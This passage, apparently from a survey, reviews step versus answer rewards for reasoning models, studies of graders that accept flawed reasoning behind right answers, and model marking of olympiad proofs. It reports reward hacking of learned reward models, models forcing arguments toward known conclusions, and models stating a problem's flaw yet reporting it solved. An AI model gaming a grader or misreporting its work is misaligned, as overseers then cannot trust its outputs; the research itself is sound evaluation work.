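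The other gap, between step labels and whole-solution labels from the same PRM, has a different cause. Both kinds of label record the same judgement of the same solution, and the only difference is that step labels also mark where the first mistake is. This helps most on hard problems, where nearly every solution fails and another "failed" label gives a reward model very little new information.

The experiment treated the large PRM's judgements as correct, so the small models could repeat its mistakes. It also again measured success by the final answer, so it doesn't show whether the selected solutions had fewer wrong steps.

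#### Newer exams

Lightman and colleagues also tested the large reward models on recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in pretraining. These were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
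| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The paper's text gives the total as 224 questions, but the exams add up to 234, which also fits the PRM's combined score. The PRM's overall lead over the ORM is about 21 questions.

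The outcome reward model (ORM) beat majority voting only on the AMC, whose past papers are one source of the MATH problems. It did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams. The process reward model (PRM) beat majority voting on every exam. With 45 to 60 questions per exam, these results are only suggestive, but they fit the idea that a model trained on answer labels learns cues specific to its training problems.

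Lightman and colleagues call the shift to new questions modest. These were still short, high-school-level exam questions with answers that are easy to check. The reward models had not been trained to grade chemistry, but GPT-4's pretraining data included plenty of it. A research problem that takes days and has no answer key would be a much larger shift.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final-answer error between answer labels and step labels, while Lightman and colleagues found a large one. The two studies are most alike where Uesato and colleagues used an outcome reward model (ORM) or a process reward model (PRM) to choose among an imitation-trained model's solutions. There, 14.8% of final answers were wrong with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM, a difference of about nine problems in 1,319.

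Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of supervision, since they had about 80 times as many step labels as the earlier study. Their own curves suggest that a small number of step labels gives results similar to a large number of answer labels, and that adding more step labels then gives better results. The earlier PRM's design also supports this explanation, because it was a lightly adjusted ORM and had little chance to behave very differently from one.

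Difficulty probably matters too, since a strong model makes few mistakes on grade-school problems, which leaves fewer for step labels to mark. But it can't be the main explanation, because the PRM led at every level when Lightman and colleagues split the MATH problems into five levels of difficulty. On the easiest fifth, the ORM got slightly worse as it had more samples to choose from, an instance of Goodhart's law.

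The large effect in the 2022 study was on traces, which the 2023 study didn't measure, so the two results are compatible. Step labels may reduce trace error even when there are few of them but improve the choice of answers only when there are many.

### The turn to answer rewards

Lightman and colleagues expected their results to encourage process supervision, but the best-known reasoning models that followed mostly learned from answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, rewarding it for right answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the required tags. During training, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. According to *Stop Summation* (2025), another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, also trained its model Kimi k1.5 with automatically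 checked rewards for whole responses.

DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) and gives three reasons for dropping them. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, correct steps are hard to identify, because models label steps unreliably and people can't label enough of them. Third, a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it to keep up takes more computation and complicates the whole procedure.

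Steps became even harder to define and label as models changed. The annotators in both earlier studies looked for the first mistake, which makes sense for a short, direct solution. R1 wrote nearly 9,000 tokens per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems, and often went back to recheck an earlier step and try something else. If a model makes a mistake in its third step and corrects it in its tenth, a scheme that treats everything after the first mistake as wrong penalises the correction.

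The argument about reward hacking also applies to learned outcome reward models, which DeepSeek rejected for reasoning tasks on the same grounds. Its choice was mainly between learned graders and exact checks, and mathematics offers exact checks for answers but not for steps written in prose. DeepSeek also says that PRMs are good at reranking a model's best responses, the use that Lightman and colleagues tested, but that in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefit was small compared with the extra computation.

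The reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the final model, R1, the developers added a few thousand readable examples before reinforcement learning and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward slightly reduced performance. Both changes addressed the form of the reasoning, and for mathematics the developers still gave no separate reward for correct steps.

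The journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation, not large-scale human annotation. The AIME scores support this conclusion for answers, but they don't measure trace error. Training on answers could also change how much the written reasoning contributes to the answer.

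DeepSeek's account is unusually open, but it describes a model from January 2025, so it is weak evidence of how developers reward the strongest models of late 2026. Academic work from 2026 still treats answer rewards as the standard method. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, call automatically checked rewards a core driver of progress in reasoning models. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, say that recent studies of training with such rewards base them almost exclusively on the final answer.

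### Step scores under reinforcement learning

Answer rewards give GRPO nothing to learn from when every attempt at a problem fails, because it learns from differences between the attempts in a group. This weakness is one reason researchers remain interested in step scores. With 16 attempts per problem, the number DeepSeek sampled, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail every attempt about 72% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got no reward on 46% of MATH training problems, and still none on 40% after one pass of training.

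*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) examined 3,000 failed attempts and found at least one correct step in 88% of them. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the attempt. An answer reward treats that opening the same way as the mistake that follows it. The implicit step rewards that Sullivan and Koller found in GRPO don't help when every attempt in a group fails, because all the answer rewards are zero.

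#### Step scores as a fallback

Agrawal and colleagues trained the same models with three different rewards. The first used only answer checks, and the second used only the product of a PRM's step scores. The third, their own method, used answer checks unless every attempt in the group had failed, in which case it used the step scores. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got 24.8% right with answer checks, 10.0% with the PRM alone and 27.8% with their method. The 7-billion-parameter model got 42.0%, 40.9% and 43.6%, respectively.

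Replacing the answer check with a process reward model (PRM) severely harmed the small model's performance and slightly harmed the larger one's. During training, the model learned to get higher PRM scores, but its share of right answers hardly changed. Using the PRM only where the answer check gave no signal avoided most of these problems.

The fallback improved scores by about 3 and 1.6 percentage points. The benefit sounds larger in the paper's abstract, which reports improvements of about 20% and 12%, because those figures are averages of relative gains. For the larger model, one of the six relative gains is 50%, from solving three AIME problems instead of two. A corrected version of GRPO that uses only answers also reached 26.6% with the small model, so most of the improvement there didn't require step scores.

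How to turn step scores into rewards is also unsettled. Agrawal and colleagues credit each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, which worked better in their tests than using each step's score alone. But if five steps all score 0.8, they receive 4.0, 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8, so the first step gets five times the credit of the last although the PRM rated them equally. *Stop Summation* argues for using the minimum instead of a sum, and reports reward hacking and collapses in training with PRMs.

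*TreeRL* (2025) addresses a different problem: a PRM trained in advance has learned from an earlier model's solutions. Citing DeepSeek's experience, it says that such a PRM adds almost nothing in reinforcement learning. It instead gets process supervision from a tree search that the model runs during training, so the scores are based on the solutions the model currently writes.

#### Better answers with worse traces

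In July 2026 Palandye and colleagues reported that step rewards alone beat answer rewards for a very small model, the opposite of what Agrawal and colleagues found. They used GRPO to train a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. Their step reward was the share of the model's steps whose calculated value matched one in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They also tried weighted mixtures of step and answer rewards.

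| Reward | Right answers (1,319 questions) | Valid traces (45 questions) | Steps matching the reference (45 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |

The ten-point lead in right answers is too large to be due to chance in which questions were in the test. It could still be due to chance in training, because Palandye and colleagues trained each version only once. Accuracy also didn't change steadily with the weight on steps. A mixture with 10% weight on steps got 49.3% right, less than the version trained on answers alone.

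According to the abstract, step rewards also produced more valid steps and solutions closer in length to the reference. But in the results table, the model trained only with step rewards had the smallest share of valid traces, and its solutions differed most from the reference length. Before any reinforcement learning, 56% of the model's traces were valid, so training with either reward alone seems to have made the reasoning worse while the answers improved. With only 45 questions, 22% is ten traces and 40% is eighteen, so the exact figures mean little.

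The design of the reward probably explains this. The reward depends only on whether a step arrives at an expected number, so a step with the right value and a nonsensical justification gets full credit, while a valid step on a different route from the reference solution gets none. This is closer to a series of small answer checks than to the marking that human annotators did for Uesato and colleagues. The denser feedback may well have helped the model find right answers, but it did not specifically reward connecting the steps into a valid argument.

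## Tests of whether graders notice planted errors

The value a step-checking grader adds to an answer key depends on how often it catches flawed reasoning behind a right answer. To measure this, researchers plant an error in the reasoning of a correct solution, leave the final answer unchanged, and ask the grader to mark it. Flawed reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, so a grader can do well on ordinary mistakes by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, without reading the steps. A grader that does this would give the altered solutions full marks.

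The test also needs sound solutions as controls, since a grader that rejected everything would catch every planted error. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a test with faults planted in the records of AI agents. Two model graders flagged clean records more often than faulty ones when the fault was a claim that contradicted the final state of the system.

### The Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning study

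In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning (VAIR), a dataset of 1,001 flawed solutions to grade-school and competition problems, and checked the solutions by hand.

| Flaw | How the researchers made it | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Delete a fact from the question, so that the solution relies on something nobody supplied | 258 |
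| Shuffled steps | Put the steps in random order | 259 |
| Missing step | Remove a step that the argument needs | 228 |
| Circular argument | Have a model assert the answer in academic-sounding language | 256 |

Two control sets contain 861 solutions each, one with sound reasoning and right answers, the other with flawed reasoning and wrong answers. Graders marked each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 means no flaws. Any lower mark for a flawed solution counts as detection. Nine reasoning models and 195 US adults used the same rubric and the same six worked examples, and also solved problems from scratch.

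| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | at least 94.7% | 80.8% |
| Give full marks to a sound solution | 90.5–96.6% | 83.1% |
| Detect a flaw when the answer is wrong | 97.4–99.9% | 80.3% |
| Detect a flaw when the answer is right | 25.2–83.4% | 74.5% |

OpenAI's o1 has the lowest figure in the last row and Claude Fable 5 has the highest. GPT-5 detected 51.6%. The models wrote more when grading these solutions than when solving the problems, so their failures weren't due to a lack of effort.

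Sun and colleagues stress that people outperformed most of the models on the broken solutions. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because people saw only grade-school problems, while the models also graded competition problems and did worse on those. People were also harsher in general, marking down 17% of the sound solutions. Averaging the detection rate with the acceptance rate for sound solutions gives 79% for people, at most 74% for GPT-5 and about 87% or more for Claude Fable 5, so the best model was a better grader than the average participant. Oddly, the models were much worse at grading solutions than at solving the same problems themselves.

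A model had written the wrong-answer controls, so graders might have caught them by recognising its style. To test this, Sun and colleagues made 240 new controls that imitated the style of the original solutions. Five models still caught between 89% and 99.6% of them. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 97% to 89%, so style had helped it somewhat.

One of the circular solutions answers a problem about a boy with 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. It invokes a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", under which the number of trucks is "axiomatically mandated to be 20". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting it with the equation t + 2t = 60, which appears nowhere in it, and treating the invented principle as a matter of style. Sun and colleagues class this as inventing an excuse for a flaw. The mark is more defensible than that suggests, because the solution correctly checks that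 20 and its double add up to 60, although it doesn't derive the 20.

### Answer confirmation bias

Sun and colleagues attribute the failures largely to answer confirmation bias, meaning that a right answer makes a grader more willing to accept the steps. They offer three kinds of evidence.

Another model sorted the graders' written reasoning into categories. Graders often solved the problem independently, then either overlooked the flaw or made up a reason to accept it. The made-up reasons largely disappeared when the answer was wrong. The sorting is rough, though. The sorting model agreed with human labels on whether a grader had solved the problem independently or traced the steps in 73 of 100 transcripts, compared with about 51 expected by chance. For some commercial models, it had only summaries of the reasoning.

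The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activations. For the open model GPT-oss-20B, a probe trained on solutions that the model had graded correctly could tell sound solutions from broken ones about 89% of the time. It did worse than chance on broken solutions that the model had graded as sound. Sun and colleagues conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of validity. But the true label and the model's grade always matched in the probe's training data, so the probe may have learned to predict the grade. If it did, it would have to fail on the broken solutions that the model had graded as sound.

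A probe trained on all the cases, including the fooled ones, gives a different picture for some flaws. These are the ranges for three open models:

| Flaw | Detected by the model's verdict | Detected by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 88–100% | 96–98% |
| Missing premise | 63–73% | 66–78% |
| Shuffled steps | 17–50% | 84–93% |
| Missing step | 14–41% | 57–70% |

The model seems to contain information about shuffled steps even when its verdict doesn't reflect it. This fits better with the model detecting the disorder but not penalising it than with the claim that its representation is corrupted. The probe could also be detecting an unusual text order that the model doesn't represent as a logical fault.

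The strongest evidence comes from changing the model's activations at the final answer. For each broken solution that an open model had accepted, the researchers made a copy with the final answer raised by one. They recorded the model's activations at the answer in the copy and inserted them while the model graded the original. This changed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts to "incorrect", depending on the model. Replacing the answer in the text with the wrong one had about the same effect.

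This shows that the verdicts depend heavily on the final answer. It doesn't show that the model evaluates the steps any better when the answer is wrong, because a solution with a wrong answer should be rejected anyway. In one printed example, GPT-oss-20B accepted an algebra solution made of empty jargon. After the correct answer was swapped for a wrong one, it rejected the solution because a coefficient was off by one, and it did not object to the jargon.

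#### Process reward models

In an appendix, Sun and colleagues tested three PRMs and one model that grades whole solutions. All four were worse at detecting flawed solutions when the final answer was right. The best, a PRM with 7 billion parameters, detected 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers and 67.8% of those with right answers. It caught 91% of the circular arguments but only 49% of the missing steps, and the other three models caught even fewer missing steps.

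Sun and colleagues suggest two causes. A PRM may give too little weight to earlier steps when it judges each step, which would explain why it misses gaps between individually correct steps. Or the bias may come from training labels based on sampled completions, because a strong model can often reach the right answer despite a gap. The second explanation only partly fits the 7-billion-parameter PRM, because Zhang and colleagues, who developed it, kept a training solution only if a model grader agreed with the sampled completions about where the error was.

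### Are the planted flaws really errors?

A mathematician might object that some of these solutions are correct but badly written. In one shuffled solution, about a man watching a 52-hour show, every calculation is present and correct, but they are in the wrong order. GPT-5.4 remarked on the order, found "no real logical flaw" and gave full marks. Another solution, with a step missing, is about a cyclist who stops 20 miles into a 60-mile trip and again 15 miles before the end. It gives the distance remaining after the first stop as 40 miles and the distance between the stops as 25 miles, but omits the subtraction 40 − 15, which many teachers would accept.

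The objection only partly holds for shuffled steps, because a shuffled solution gets 1 out of 3 in one of the six worked examples. GPT-5.4 therefore noticed the problem but failed to apply the rubric. None of the examples shows a missing step. The rubric mentions "logical leaps" but leaves the grader to decide how large a leap has to be to count.

People were also close to chance at detecting missing steps. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) likewise reports that omissions were the hardest errors for people to detect in a model's explanation, and that people who agreed with the model's verdict detected fewer errors. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) deleted up to 70% of the middle steps from correct solutions and asked three models to rate completeness from 0 to 4. Even at 70%, the average rating was about 3, which is hard to explain as leniency toward gaps the models had noticed.

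Overlooking a missing premise is much harder to excuse, since the solution depends on a fact that isn't in the question. The open models still overlooked 27% to 37% of missing premises. Models can fail in a similar way when they solve problems. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, gave three recent models physically impossible problems. In 12 of 90 replies the model failed to reject the problem, and in 11 of those 12 it had stated the flaw, solved a corrected version and still reported the original as solved. Noticing a flaw is a separate ability from acting on it, and a grader's mark measures only whether it acted.

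VAIR's overall detection rates therefore make graders appear to overlook errors in mathematics more often than they do. The rates better measure whether a grader applies a strict standard of reasoning when the answer gives it no reason to.

### Errors that nobody planted

The flaws in VAIR are also artificial, and models rarely write their steps in random order. But flawed reasoning behind right answers is fairly common in ordinary output, at least from small models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that 50% to 69% of right answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had flawed reasoning, although the figure depends on the cutoff chosen for an automatic score. The "miracle steps" that Mang and colleagues found, where a correct result appears without a derivation, closely resemble VAIR's missing steps.

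In ProcessBench, the best-known benchmark of natural errors, a grader must identify the first wrong step in a model-written solution or report that there is none. The grader's score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the first wrong step and the share of sound solutions it accepts. This mean is low when either share is low, so a grader can't score well by accepting nearly everything. A grader that accepts 88% of sound solutions but finds 4% of the errors scores about 8, whereas the ordinary average would be 46.

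The open model Llama-3.3-70B had roughly the same rates on a harder benchmark, *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, and experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. A process reward model with 72 billion parameters scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify, where GPT-5 scored 69.7. Weak graders failed because they marked almost every step correct.

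*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent scores for small open models. With a standard prompt, Qwen3-8B scored 65.9 on ProcessBench without extended reasoning and 22.4 on Hard2Verify with extended reasoning. When the model missed an error, its written check often repeated the wrong calculation instead of redoing it. Newer large models probably do much better than GPT-5 did in 2025.

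GPT-5 scored 89.5 when it only had to decide whether a whole Hard2Verify solution was correct, yet it passed nearly half of VAIR's flawed solutions to much easier problems. One likely reason is that 78.5% of the Hard2Verify items are open-ended, typically proofs, so there is often no short answer to confirm. The two benchmarks also contain different kinds of flaw, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of having a short answer to confirm.

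Judging process reward models (PRMs) only by the answers they select can favor one that is worse at finding natural errors. Zhang and colleagues trained one PRM on human step labels and another on more than three times as much data labeled using sampled completions. The PRM trained on human labels averaged 56.5 on ProcessBench, against 40.1 for the other. But when each chose among eight solutions, the PRM trained on human labels picked a right answer 64.9% of the time, and the other 65.9%.

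### The correct answer trap

The same problem arises with human reasoning. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) studied 20,964 answers, each with a short explanation, that pupils gave to 15 questions on a mathematics platform. A pupil working out (−8) − (−5) might write that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the negatives make it −3. The answer is right, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. Imran and Bulathwela call a grader's failure to notice such misconceptions the correct answer trap.

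Only 1.6% of the responses combined a right answer with a misconception, and two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of these cases. In both questions, a common mistake gives the right number. The chance that bad reasoning reaches the right answer, *g* in the theory above, can therefore vary greatly between questions, and question writers can reduce it by changing the numbers.

Small models trained for the task recognised nearly all the wrong answers but detected at most 57% of the misconceptions behind right answers. Gemini 3 Flash, without special training, detected 84%. Such cases are rare, so by the researchers' estimate it still raised about four false alarms for every correct detection. The ratio would be closer to three to one if it checked only right answers.

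Imran and Bulathwela also tested Gemini 3 Flash on model-written competition solutions in which people had found errors. It detected 93.5% of the flawed solutions when the final answer was wrong and 83% when it was right. This 10.5-point drop is the most useful estimate of the effect on natural errors, and it is much smaller than the drop for most models on VAIR. Part of it may be due to errors being subtler when they leave the answer correct. The miss rate rises from 6.5% to 17%, so a checker validated on solutions with wrong answers could miss about two and a half times as many flawed solutions with right answers as expected.

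### When the grader knows the answer

In the earlier example of a hard set of problems, 90 of the 190 right answers came from invalid reasoning. Suppose a developer keeps only the right answers that get full marks from a model grader, and the grader performs as it did on VAIR. The invalid share would fall from 47% to about 42% with o1, 32% with GPT-5 and 14% with Claude Fable 5. Process scores from o1 would be almost useless for checking the reasoning behind right answers, while those from Claude Fable 5 would remove most of the invalid solutions. A grader's accuracy on a mixture of right and wrong answers obscures this difference, because wrong answers are easy to grade and an answer key would catch them anyway.

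One remedy for this bias is to hide the answer from the grader. In the evaluation system of *Apodex Discovery* (2026), the process grader sees only the record of the work and doesn't know the outcome or which system did the work. This prevents the official result from influencing the grader, but a capable grader can still work out the answer itself. The bias appeared in Sun and colleagues' study even though they never gave their graders an answer key.

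Hiding the answer should therefore help most on problems that the grader can't solve, but the grader is exposed to a different bias on those problems. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked models to judge answers to factual questions, first without and then with the reasoning behind them. Only 23% of the answers were right. A weak judge, Qwen3-8B, accepted 58% of all the answers without the reasoning and 88% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43% to 19%, so it evidently used the reasoning to find mistakes, although it also rejected more right answers. But when a stronger model had written the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers after reading it. The judges had to answer without reasoning first, which probably made them easier to persuade.

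Another option is to hide everything after the step being judged. Mittal and Arike replaced one step in each of 450 correct solutions with an illogical one. When o4-mini saw the solution only up to the step it was judging, it caught 92% of the bad steps and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the good ones. When it saw the whole solution, it reported an error in 94% of the altered solutions and 40% of the unaltered ones. The lower false-alarm rate is per step, however, and the median solution had 13 steps. If false alarms were independent, about three-quarters of sound 13-step solutions would get at least one at that rate.

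Asking graders for a verdict on every step of a complete solution has mixed results. When Pandit and colleagues compared this with asking directly for the first error, step verdicts raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered the scores of 11 of the 23 models. Sun and colleagues had already told their graders to work step by step. Whatever the prompt, a missing step has no line of its own to mark wrong, so the grader has to notice a gap between two correct lines.

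Telling graders to be stricter mostly replaces missed errors with false alarms. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a more critical prompt raised the share of first errors that Qwen3-8B found on Hard2Verify from 13% to 18%, but lowered the share of sound solutions it accepted from 94% to 79%. By contrast, Imran and Bulathwela found in *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) that a mark scheme describing the expected method reduced one model's false alarms from 25% to 18% without changing how many misconceptions it detected.

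They also propose a separate mark for explanations that are too brief to judge. A pupil who gets this mark would then answer a new question on which the suspected mistake would give a wrong answer. For the pupil who wrote −3, the question could be (−5) − (−8). They have generated a few such questions but haven't yet tried them on pupils. The approach depends on someone guessing the faulty rule correctly, but the new answer can then be marked with an ordinary answer key.

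## Written proofs marked by experts and by models

The first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is to prove that, for any positive integers k and d, the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are all greater than d for every large enough odd n. The problem states the conclusion, so anyone can copy it as the last line of their proof. In the earlier formula, g is 1, since every invalid proof reaches the required result. An answer key therefore can't separate good attempts from bad ones, and the marker has to read the argument.

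Other olympiad problems ask for a specific answer, such as all pairs of integers with some property, but contestants must still prove that the answer is right.

### Marks out of seven

Major olympiads mark each problem from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme that sets out what earns points. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, print the scheme they used for the second USAMO problem of 2025. The problem is to prove that a polynomial P has a non-real root, given that P has no repeated roots and that every degree-k factor of P has at least one zero coefficient.

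| Part of the proof | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to the case where P has degree k + 1 | 1 |
| Show that two of P's factors lack the same power of x | 2 |
| Deduce that a smaller factor has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots | 2 |

The scheme also gives at most 5 to a proof with a flaw in the last part, at most 3 to one that stops after the second part, and nothing for checking particular examples. This is process grading, but it weighs a step by its role in the argument, whereas a process reward model scores each line.

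Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write marking schemes from reference solutions, and their experts judged about 85% of the schemes sound. Five experts then marked 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems, using the schemes as a guide and giving credit for valid approaches that the schemes did not include. For the 41% of proofs that at least two experts marked, the marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

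In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and had two experts mark the 48 resulting solutions. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time, so a one-point difference between two proofs is weak evidence that one is better.

### The Open Proof Corpus

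*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) was the first large collection of human marks for model-written proofs. It has 5,062 proofs by six models, covering 1,010 problems, most of them from high-school olympiads. The 13 markers had taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They passed or failed each proof, with a short reason, and passed 43% overall.

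A pass meant that the proof would earn at least 5 of the 7 points. Other studies use different criteria. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) requires 6, and *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gives 7 only for a complete argument and 0 if any step the argument depends on is unproved. The shares of proofs counted as correct are therefore not directly comparable across studies.

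Two people marked about a tenth of the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues infer that each marker is wrong about 5% of the time, since two independent markers with that error rate would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90.5%. This assumes that markers are as likely to pass a flawed proof as to fail a correct one. But most disagreements arose because one marker overlooked an error. If markers made only that kind of mistake, the same agreement rate would mean that each misses about 9% of the flawed proofs. The true figure would be higher still if both markers missed some of the same errors, because those misses don't lower the agreement rate.

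#### Right answers without valid proofs

The markers read the proofs behind the right answers to 112 problems from competitions that ask only for a final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar accuracy on answers alone. When Dekoninck and colleagues counted an answer only if its proof was valid, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

Some of o3's drop may be due to style. The prompt included an instruction not to skip steps, and the markers had instructions to fail a proof that left out heavy algebra even if it outlined the method, so a terse but sound argument could fail.

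The models also seldom admitted that they were stuck. More than 1,700 failed proofs contained only 114 such admissions, all but five of them from o3.

#### Recurring errors

Many of the errors look like attempts to force an argument to reach a conclusion known in advance. In one proof, DeepSeek-R1 showed that a sum S is at least 3 and then concluded that 3 − S/3 is at least 2, when it is at most 2. Grok 3 Mini had to prove a statement about every acute triangle. It considered an equilateral triangle and some numerical examples, attributed the discrepancies to rounding, and appealed to symmetry for the general case.

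Models had particular trouble with geometry. They confused the orientation of angles or the order of points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the wrong pair of equal angles in an isosceles triangle. The same model cited one geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist in more than 15 solutions, often to problems unrelated to geometry, seemingly when it could not find a way to continue the proof.

### Olympiad results since 2025

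These models and their scores are now old, and results improved quickly even within 2025. In March of that year, *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reported serious flaws in models' proofs for the six USAMO problems. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), also cited by Dekoninck and colleagues, found no model that solved more than 5% of a large set of IMO shortlist problems. In the Open Proof Corpus, o4-mini solved almost 20% of the shortlist problems it tried. At the IMO in July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35 of 42 points. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to score all 42 a year later.

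Claude Fable 5 also completed all six of the 2026 problems in unofficial tests described in the *AutoFyn Technical Report*. A second frontier model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Weaker models did not solve Problem 3 in any of 18 runs. Olympiad marks therefore no longer separate the best models, though they can still rank weaker ones.

The 2026 olympiad was also a useful test of model graders, because official markers read proofs that models had already marked. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry from NVIDIA that the official markers gave 30 points, one more than a gold medal required. During the contest, the system accepted a proof only if 16 separate model judgements all rated it complete and correct. Its internal marks came to about 32 points, as did those of a separate jury of models that marked the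 proofs afterwards.

The whole excess came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official markers gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the model graders share a blind spot. The error was small, at two points across two proofs, but sixteen judgements and a second jury did not remove it. Agreement between model graders with similar weaknesses provides much less assurance than agreement between independent human readers.

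### How closely model graders match experts

Even in 2025, models and human graders appeared to agree closely when marking proofs as pass or fail. Dekoninck and colleagues tested graders on 292 proofs from the corpus. GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 89.3% of them, and on 90.8% when it took a majority vote over five attempts. Two human graders agreed with each other on 90.4%, but that figure is for all the double-marked proofs in the corpus, not these 292.

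In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested models as graders on a set of proofs, only 36% of which were correct. A grader that failed every proof would have scored 64%, and GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%. The researchers also trained a very small classifier on numerical summaries of the problems and proofs. It scored 75.3%, about five points more than Claude Sonnet 4, though it had no real ability to follow an argument. It could use cues such as the subject, since models usually failed at geometry. Another cue was a row of dashes between sections, a habit of the OpenAI models that wrote many of the correct proofs.

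Errors in the human labels also limit how high a grader can score. If markers are wrong on about one proof in twenty, a perfect grader would score only about 95%, and small differences among strong graders may just reflect the markers' mistakes.

Models also have trouble grading their own proofs. The model o3 correctly graded 76.9% of its own proofs and 85% to 88% of those by three other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were also least accurate when grading their own.

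#### What a marking scheme adds

Marks out of seven are harder to match. Ma and colleagues varied what the grader saw along with the problem and the proof. These are the results for o3:

| Extra material | Average error (points) | Within one point of the expert | Average over-marking (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 49.5% | 0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | 0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | −0.38 |
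| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 |

The final system, ProofGrader, takes the median of five such marks, each made with both documents. Its average error is 0.93 points, and its mark is within one point of the expert's 77.7% of the time, about ten percentage points below the agreement between experts.

Without the extra material, the grader scored good proofs too low and bad ones too high, adding an average of 1.7 points to proofs that deserved 0 to 2. Apparently it could recognize relevant mathematics in a proof but not judge how close the proof was to complete. The grader was also less accurate when Ma and colleagues replaced the marking scheme with a newly generated one, so part of its accuracy comes from using the same scheme as the experts.

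The finer scale helps in choosing the best of several proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, then used graders to choose the best one for each problem. The proofs chosen with ProofGrader averaged 4.14 points. Those chosen with a pass-or-fail grader averaged only 2.48, because it can't rank two proofs that both pass. Experts choosing the best proof every time would have averaged 4.62.

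In October 2026 a gap between models and experts remained. Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models on their 48 flawed solutions, and none agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. Their method has a model argue for each mark from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly judge which argument is fairest, making more attempts on the promising marks. Its grading error was 14% lower than ProofGrader's.

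#### Polished frameworks and fatal gaps

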